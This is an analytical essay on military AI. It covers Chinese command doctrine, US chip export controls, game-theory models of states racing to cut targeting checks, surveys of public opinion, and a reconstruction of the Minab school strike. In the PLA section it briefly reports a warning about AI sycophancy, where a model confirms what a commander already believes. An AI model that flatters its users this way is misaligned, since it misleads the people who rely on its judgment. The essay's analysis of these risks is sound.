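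PLA practice may be less rigid than this suggests. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* finds that front-line commanders still turn broad objectives into specific tasks and may use their forces independently to achieve a superior's purpose. It predicts that new regulations will define which decisions they can make on the spot. After the purges, however, officers may be reluctant to use that freedom, since an independent decision that goes wrong could look like disloyalty.

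Better networks could also make centralisation worse. A general who can see live video from a single platoon may be tempted to command it. In the PLA Daily article *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan (2026) warn commanders against this and tell them to focus on the whole battle. They also warn against delegating too much, arguing that units that act on their own without firm rules may seek destruction for its own sake, break the rules of engagement and even cross political red lines.

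### Access to advanced chips

A drone can recognise a truck using a small, cheap processor like those found in Russian weapons, but training a large language model takes thousands of advanced chips. Chinese developers have relied heavily on chips from the American company Nvidia. At least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report republished in Ukrainian by InternetUA in August 2026. These attempts do not show how many chips the laboratories received, but they suggest that Chinese substitutes do not yet meet every need.

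The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May it issued guidance on Chinese companies' operations abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. But the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had (Holland & Knight, 2026).

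Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

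The rule probably affects the PLA indirectly, mostly through the commercial companies whose models the PLA adapts, because a military is unlikely to send secret sensor data to a rented data centre in another country. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American chips, and argue that looser export controls would help it. Tighter controls could delay the next generation of these models, but the PLA could keep using those that Chinese companies have already released. Tighter controls would also do little to stop it from training small image-recognition models, which need far less computing power. Chip controls therefore constrain the command brain more than they constrain drones that look for ships.

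China's military AI has its own doctrine, companies and political rules, but some of it depends on American hardware, which also weakens the claim of parallel development.

### The case that party control keeps people in charge

The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army, so it has good reason to keep machines from deciding when to use force. It can keep officers in line by promoting, watching and punishing them, but it cannot discipline a program this way. It also fears any unit that acts without permission, whether people or software made the decision.

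Chinese military writers argue that people should keep authority over decisions made with AI. Sun and Li call the human commander the last and most critical "gate" in a decision. If a system's instructions conflict with the plan of operations, they want people to step in at once and take back the authority to decide. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) assigns value judgments and final responsibility to people. In a 2024 article summarised in The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), PLA Daily described AI as a tool that should work under human judgment. In June 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that PLA Daily had warned of AI sycophancy, in which a model confirms what a commander already believes and ignores the alternatives. This warning is more specific than the usual call for people to stay in charge, since a commander could formally approve every decision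 and still learn nothing from the machine.

Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that gave the final decision or responsibility to a human commander and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase comes from more writing about the subject and only a little from a stronger emphasis on human commanders.

The newspaper is the official paper of the Central Military Commission, and *PLA Daily Translation* notes that editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions. The articles are therefore good evidence of the official line but poor evidence of what officers would do in combat. They defend human command mainly on operational grounds. Lim found that arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumber arguments about party control by more than 20 to one, though he cautions that an operational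 argument can also serve a political purpose.

Keeping people in charge also does not necessarily protect civilians. Sun and Li want a person to stop a unit from crossing a political red line, and the party decides where that line is.

### The case that party control favours machines over officers

If the leadership thinks its officers are inexperienced or disloyal, it may prefer advice from software. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Nouwens suggests that if senior officers remain corrupt, the leadership could turn to AI command to get around disloyalty. Lim links this to the purges and argues that Xi may be betting on technology to repair the damage political control has done to the command.

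Some Chinese military writing favours much more automation. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to the same Bloomberg report. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) opens with a remark by Friedrich Engels that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. But neither passage proposes replacing disloyal officers with machines. Zhu's case rests on speed and battlefield awareness, and another article in the same journal recommends that people and machines decide together. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI.

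The idea that the party will choose machines over officers is therefore mostly an inference by foreign researchers from what the PLA buys and whom Xi removes. Far more Chinese texts support the view that people will stay in charge, but all of them are official. Xi's own statements are consistent with either view. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that in a speech on 17 July 2026 he called for AI to remain under human control at all times, though the speech was about AI in general. Bloomberg reported that in the same month he told the party's leadership to expand the military use of AI and autonomous technology.

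Both readings could be correct at different ranks. Software that sends information and recommendations straight to the top could leave the final decision with Xi, keeping a person in charge as the articles promise, while reducing the influence of the officers in between. In targeting, those officers include the people who might notice that a building is no longer a barracks, and nobody at the top has time to check thousands of targets. Centralised political control could therefore grow even as individual strikes became harder to control.

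### How the Chinese military reads Maven

*美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 PLA Daily article by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin on China Military Online, treats the Maven Smart System as a success. Zhang and Li write that Maven's new status as a program of record marks its change from an experiment to permanent infrastructure. Citing foreign media, they say that Maven helped coordinate the American operation in Venezuela. Their claims about its speed in Iran resemble those of American officials, and they offer no independent evidence. If Chinese planners rely on such accounts, they may overestimate what Maven can do.

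The article is more useful on Maven's weaknesses. Zhang and Li write that its accuracy falls markedly under heavy jamming, in cities and against camouflage and decoys. They add that storing so much secret data in one place creates a security risk, that the volume of output can overwhelm commanders and that allies' data laws make intelligence sharing fragile. An opponent could exploit the first two weaknesses. All except the problem with allies' laws would also apply to a Chinese version.

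Zhang and Li mention that Maven takes limits on collateral damage into account, but they don't discuss wrong strikes in Iran or how carefully people approved the targets. In March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin, addressing a wider public, criticised the unrestricted military use of AI when asked about Venezuela and Iran, and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies. Zhang and Li, writing for soldiers, don't repeat that warning. They present the speed of Maven's strikes as an achievement, but they don't call for China to drop human approval in order to keep up.

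## Does competition push states to weaken their checks?

The phrase "AI arms race" can refer to three kinds of competition. In a race for quantity, rivals keep raising their weapons spending in response to each other. In a race to field, each state tries to put a new system into service before the other does. In a race to cut safety checks, each state drops tests or human review because it fears falling behind. These can happen together or separately. For example, a state could buy a million well-tested drones, or field a new program early by hiring more testers. It could also skip tests when it has no rival. Only the race to cut checks directly affects whether states can control these systems, and much of the evidence people offer for it concerns spending or speed.

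### Military AI spending and the definition of an arms race

Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. That definition, from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, requires two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25.

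Scharre accepts that the United States and China have the kind of rivalry an arms race requires, but finds the spending far too low to count as one. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the organisation that uses the technology best has the advantage.

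The Pentagon has since asked for much more. The Department of War, as it is now called, requests $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), about 7 per cent of a total of $1,450 billion. More than half of that is for drones, their logistics and defences against enemy drones. Lines specifically for AI, mostly computing infrastructure, come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent. A broader count by the news site MeriTalk, which adds command systems such as Maven, comes to $58.5 billion, or 4 per cent. These categories differ from the one Scharre used, but the requested share has clearly grown several times over.

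Congress is unlikely to provide most of this money. The entire $102.5 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In November 2026 Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, said that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill, *Defense, 2027*, includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Of that, an extra $3 billion is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is far less than the Pentagon wanted but more than thirteen times the group's 2026 budget, based on figures in Breaking Defense.

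Software may do worse than drones. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the military buys most of its command software from its operating accounts, which the war with Iran has drained. The White House's emergency request for $87.6 billion in June included no dedicated money for this software. Lackey discloses that he works for Onebrief, which sells such software.

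Some of the growth would also replace spending on other weapons. Freedberg's (2026) *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would weigh how many expensive traditional weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed. Wallace's definition concerns total military spending, so a shift from fighter jets to drones would not count. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its total as the largest annual discretionary defence budget in American history after inflation, but only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

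An arms race also needs a second participant, and there are no comparable public figures for Chinese or Russian spending on military AI. The 0.7 per cent figure is now out of date, but Scharre's conclusion still holds on the public evidence, which is one country's budget request, most of which its legislature has declined to fund.

### The security dilemma in targeting

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term for cases in which one state's measures for its own safety make other states less safe. Those states may then respond in ways that leave everyone worse off, even if no state wanted a conflict or increased its budget by 10 per cent.

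Targeting software can set this off because it makes hidden targets easier to find. Suppose a state has 20 mobile missile launchers and expects an enemy to find two of them in a war, leaving 18. If it learns that the enemy's new software might find 15, it can count on only five. It may build more launchers and decoys, or plan to fire its missiles earlier in a crisis, before it loses them. The new launchers or shorter warning time then makes the enemy less safe. *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, predicts that this pressure will be strongest on nuclear states with small arsenals.

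The same article argues that the side doing the targeting will also want more weapons, since a longer target list is useless without enough missiles to strike the targets. The US Navy sought a 1,200 per cent increase in production of Tomahawk cruise missiles after the war with Iran. The article concedes that there is no evidence that AI caused this demand. Any air campaign that attacked 13,000 targets would have emptied the stockpile, and the United States might have attacked nearly as many without Maven, though more slowly.

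In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre compares such a race for speed to financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on such a pause themselves and find a way to verify it.

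### The race to field: NATO and Britain

There is better evidence that states are racing to field these systems. In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its operational headquarters. NATO said the purchase took six months from the statement of the requirement, one of the fastest in its history. Britain's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" to connect the armed forces' sensors and weapons by 2027, and the government set aside more than £1 billion for it. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

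These cases show that states copy each other, but NATO and Britain copied an ally, for reasons that have little to do with winning a race, such as sharing a map with American forces. NATO's purchase also counts against the claim that states are developing these systems in parallel, since the alliance now uses the same company's product as the Pentagon. Rivals also watch each other. Chinese military writers have studied Maven as a success, and Russia and Ukraine respond to each other's drones within weeks.

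None of this shows that anyone dropped a check. NATO bought a system in which people approve the targets. Six months is not long for an alliance of 32 states to test software under its own conditions, but NATO could draw on years of American experience with the software. An outsider would need to know which tests NATO would normally have run, and which, if any, it skipped, to judge whether haste weakened the checks.

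### A two-state game

A simple game can show when it makes sense for a state to race to cut checks. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep full checks on their targeting systems or cut them. If both keep them, each gets 3 points. If only one cuts, it gains a speed advantage and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both cut, neither has an advantage and both face a faster, more dangerous war, so each gets 2. Any state that cuts also loses *k* points for the harm its own errors do to it. A's points come first in each cell.

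| | B keeps its checks | B cuts its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *k* |
| A cuts its checks | 4 − *k*, 0 | 2 − *k*, 2 − *k* |

If *k* is below 1, cutting its checks is better for A whatever B does. At *k* = 0.5, A gets 3.5 instead of 3 if B keeps its checks, and 1.5 instead of 0 if B cuts them. B reasons the same way, so both cut and get 1.5 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept their checks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to keep checks is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

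If *k* is between 1 and 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A now does best by matching B. If B keeps its checks, A gets 3 for keeping its own and less than 3 for cutting them. If B cuts, A is better off cutting too. A should keep its checks if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is greater than 2 − *k*. That threshold is 80 per cent at *k* = 1.2 and 20 per cent at *k* = 1.8. Trust therefore matters much more here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Rhetoric does too, because a minister who announces that the other side has abandoned its safeguards can start the race if people believe the claim.

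If *k* is above 2, a state does best to keep its checks whatever its rival does. At *k* = 2.5, if B cuts its checks, A gets only 0 for keeping its own, but it would get −0.5 for cutting them too.

The two states may also have different values of *k*. If B's is 0.5, B will cut its checks whatever the other state does. A cautious state with a *k* of 1.5 would keep its checks against a rival like itself, but against B it gets 0.5 for cutting them and 0 for keeping them, so it cuts too. A reckless rival can therefore lead a more careful state to cut its checks, but only if the careful state's *k* is below 2.

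The cost *k* covers only the harm that the state itself bears. A wrong strike wastes a bomb, leaves the real target intact and may kill the state's own soldiers, all of which counts toward *k*. The deaths of foreign civilians do not automatically count. Suppose a state's errors do 0.8 of harm to the state and another 2 to civilians abroad. If none of the civilian harm counts, *k* is 0.8 and the state will cut its checks. If half counts, *k* is 1.8 and the state will keep them as long as it has a little trust in its rival. If all of it counts, *k* is 2.8 and the state will keep them whatever it expects its rival to do.

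Killing civilians can lead to court cases, compensation payments and angry voters, drive away a state's allies, and help its enemy recruit. American pressure was one reason Israel slowed its bombing of Gaza. But a state faces very few of these consequences for deaths that nobody counts, so the British ministry's poor records on civilian harm matter even before its new targeting system is in service.

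The game leaves out a lot. Real states interact repeatedly and can reward restraint or punish its absence. They also often cannot tell what the other side has chosen. For example, satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos but not how many minutes a foreign analyst spends on each target.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The two-state game treats checks as all or nothing and ignores how far ahead each side is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model that includes partial checks and the gap between competitors. They designed it for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but say it can apply to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

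In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

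The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability and cutting a few precautions can decide the race, but when it is large, the most capable team will usually win anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out how much safety each team chooses when no team can gain by changing its choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know:

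- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
- If everyone knows everything, the best team wins and chooses *s* = ∆/*e*, up to 1, where ∆ is its lead over the second-best team.

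With two teams and *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.3, because with any more its rival could drop all precautions and overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have gives these risks:

| µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
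| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can better judge when cutting precautions will help them win. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a danger it would face every time it won. But a team that knows it is weak can see that it will probably lose unless it cuts precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak, which is rare when µ is large. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut precautions if their capabilities are close, so the risk falls more slowly as µ grows.

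Less hostile teams take fewer risks. At µ = 2, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 33 to 19 per cent with private knowledge and from 42 to 23 per cent with public knowledge. Adding teams usually raises the risk. At µ = 2, with full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 per cent.

Later work limits the result about information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge leads rivals to race harder if they discover that they are close and to relax if they discover that they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is enough to decide the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain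 in that model, probably because neither company can be sure that the other is holding back. As in the two-state game, the companies race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high.

### How far the model fits military systems

Unlike the race in the model, military targeting has no finish line, and a state that is six months behind has not lost everything. The United States had Maven in combat years before NATO bought it, but NATO still gained from buying it. Because small leads decide less in such a race, the later work applies better than the original on this point, and more openness between states could reduce the risk.

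The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, including the one that caused it. That is close to true for an error that starts a nuclear war, but an army that strikes the wrong house usually carries on. For errors like the wrong-house strike, the model therefore predicts more caution than states have reason to show.

The model also assumes that precautions always reduce performance, but some improve it. Having a second analyst confirm a target takes time, while testing a missile's guidance against snow and camouflage makes the missile better. A state that skips the test may field it sooner and then lose because the missile performs badly.

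In the original model, only the winner's safety matters, but in a war both sides' systems fire. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers the case where the loser also affects safety. It finds that the race becomes more dangerous as that effect grows, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

The front in Ukraine probably fits the model best. The two sides are intensely hostile and almost evenly matched, and each can learn what the other has achieved by examining wreckage. The model predicts heavy risk-taking under these conditions, and both sides have taken such risks. China and the United States know much less about how well each other's systems perform. China may not even know how well its own perform, since its software has not been used in a war. In the original model, that ignorance reduces risk-taking, but a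 general who has to guess may well assume the worst about an enemy and the best about his own equipment.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance that the game would end after each further round. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. But the players were individuals, and a defence ministry has lawyers, testers and rival departments that can slow down a minister who is worried about falling behind.

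### Evidence for and against a race to cut checks

The most direct evidence comes from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Lawfare, he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. In terms of the two-state game, Hegseth believes that *k* is small compared with the cost of being slow, which gives him a reason to cut checks. But his statement does not show that the Pentagon removed any particular test or approval because of China. The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 could show this if it drops the senior review for some weapons and gives a rival's progress as the reason.

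Militaries have skipped tests when in a hurry. The V-22 Osprey is an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Because of schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused one of these crashes, which killed 19 people in April 2000. Scharre uses the case to show what a race could do to AI. But no rival was about to field a similar aircraft, and the programme manager blamed a funding deadline. The Osprey is therefore good evidence that haste weakens checks, but it doesn't show that competition between states causes the haste.

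A slow bureaucracy does little to keep a state from weakening its checks. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's chief buyer later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

Competition also gives states a reason to keep their checks, because unreliable weapons can lose battles. If targeting software mistakes decoys for launchers, a commander will run out of missiles while the real launchers keep firing. Scharre points out that militaries often insist on equipment tougher than the civilian version, even if it is heavier or harder to use, and that they want effective control over their own forces. In Ukraine, the fear of hitting friendly troops has helped keep pilots in charge of most drones near the front.

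The US Navy's submarine force is an encouraging precedent. It has an extremely low accident rate, which Scharre attributes to strict procedures, while the Soviet and Russian force has a much higher one. The Americans did not relax their standards to match a less careful rival, even during the Cold War. The game would predict this, because a failed submarine kills its own crew and *k* is very high.

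This kind of self-interest protects some checks better than others. An army has a strong reason to test whether a drone hits the vehicle it aims at and can tell the army's own tanks from the enemy's. It has a weaker reason to find out whether the vehicle belonged to a farmer. Even the tests that serve its own interests may lag behind the technology. A 2019 study that Congress requested from RAND, a research organisation, found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Militaries also tolerate a good deal of danger to their own people. Accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

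Competition probably pushes states to field systems faster, which tempts them to skip tests. But in the documented cases of skipped tests and reduced review, other causes were at least as strong, such as budget deadlines, jamming and, in Gaza, pressure from political leaders. No clear case has yet come to light of a government removing a check on its targeting because a rival had removed one.

### Public opinion in nine countries

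Voters could make states more reluctant to weaken their checks if they objected. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026, a month before the war with Iran. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were finding targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

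People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses, and the fully autonomous system came last everywhere. But its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The description may have raised the scores, since it mentioned a defensive system and enemy units on a battlefield but not civilians or mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon to meet more resistance.

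General attitudes to AI predicted support for military AI better than moral objections did. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support, though it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system.

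People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is the security dilemma: if AI is dangerous and rivals are building it, people may want their own army to have it too. Another is that people who see AI as powerful rate both its risks and its benefits highly. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also left out Russia, Israel and Ukraine, where public opinion would be most relevant to weapons already in use, and did not examine whether governments act on public opinion.

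If governments do listen to public opinion, it is more likely to restrain drones that attack without a human decision than software like Maven or Lavender. Respondents in all nine countries leaned towards accepting AI that identifies targets for air strikes, and a government that shortened human review of those targets could still tell voters that a person approves each one.

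## The Minab school strike: how a wrong target passed through the checks

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The American target database still listed it as part of that base about ten years after it had become a school.

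The US government has confirmed very little of this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which cites Bloomberg. Satellite images and videos show what the building was and what kind of missile struck the area. Almost everything known about the military's decisions comes from unnamed officials.

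### From naval base to school

The building's conversion to a school is well documented in public sources. Satellite images show that the building had been walled off from the base since 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Google Earth images show a play area as early as 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also been online for years.

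In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives a similar account from an unnamed US official, who told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who develop targets did not know.

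The target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Each target has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for Minab this was "probably" either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database. This uncertainty about who was responsible may help explain why nobody corrected the entry.

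Old imagery is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area already existed. If that date is right, even the old images showed signs of a school, but someone would have had to compare them with the label or earlier images to notice the problem. The Los Angeles Times reported that analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

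Officials have disagreed about what the military thought it was hitting. Most accounts say an outdated record listed the school as part of the naval base. One of the Post's sources said the target list identified the building as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot in the area was a target, but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the military had mistaken the school for the depot. Later reports point to an error in the record rather than a stray missile.

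### The checks before the strike

The military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon has not confirmed this. The warnings reportedly concerned the age of the data, not whether the building was a school. If the sources are right, the software flagged the old intelligence and people decided to go ahead anyway.

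Target vetting is meant to catch outdated records like this one, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign.

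Reviewers normally take another look at targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images taken at different times (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. The procedure has a weakness, because the best tool for finding changes runs only after a person suspects one.

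Military lawyers also review targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. Nobody has publicly said who approved this one. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed the error. The estimate of civilian harm had the same problem, because an officer who believed the building was an empty military facility would expect few civilian deaths.

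The number of reviews is therefore a poor measure of how much protection they gave. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong target in five. Three reviewers who each check different evidence would all miss only one in 125. But if all three rely on the same database entry, the second and third add almost no protection.

### The strike and the death toll

The bombing of Tehran began around 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab started calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45. A father told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the missile hit, so the exact time remains uncertain.

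Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The number of missiles that struck the school is disputed. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned parents. But the father recalled two more blasts only five or ten seconds after the first, and the AP reports that the calls began before any missile arrived. If the father is right, nobody had time to see the first explosion and abort the remaining strikes.

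The death tolls also differ:

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as cited in March | at least 175 | not separated |
| Iranian state media, as cited by the AP | 168 | not separated |
| Iranian state media, as cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157–168 | at least 123 |

The prosecutor's figure, which includes an unborn child, comes from Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name. These two counts are the most detailed, and they nearly agree. The figure of 182 may have come from someone mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children.

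### An inquiry the Pentagon has not published

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said in June that "mistakes are made", and later that month said he did not think the United States was responsible. The military normally assesses the damage from an important strike in three stages. Within a week of this one, the first two stages had indicated that the United States hit the school, according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence.

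A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. CNN's other sources said both could have gone ahead. The general submitted the findings in April, and Central Command kept them for further examination. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process. That could justify a long inquiry, but it does not explain why, according to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned in interviews. Central Command was still attacking targets in Iran, and the people choosing them could have used that information.

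Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out when the time was right, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Pentagon appears not to have published the report by early December. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

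### How much AI contributed

In March, current and former officials mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information. Defense One (2026) objected to descriptions of Anthropic's model Claude as the basis of the whole targeting system, since Claude was only one part of Maven.

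Bloomberg's September account of the unpublished inquiry was less favourable to the software. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, it described a chain of failures that included old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The March sources mainly explained how the record came to be wrong. The inquiry, as Bloomberg described it, also covered why nobody caught the mistake, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict.

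There is strong evidence that the record was wrong, but AI almost certainly did not create it, because the building had its own wall and entrances by early 2016, before Project Maven began in 2017. The United States also made this kind of mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul strike.

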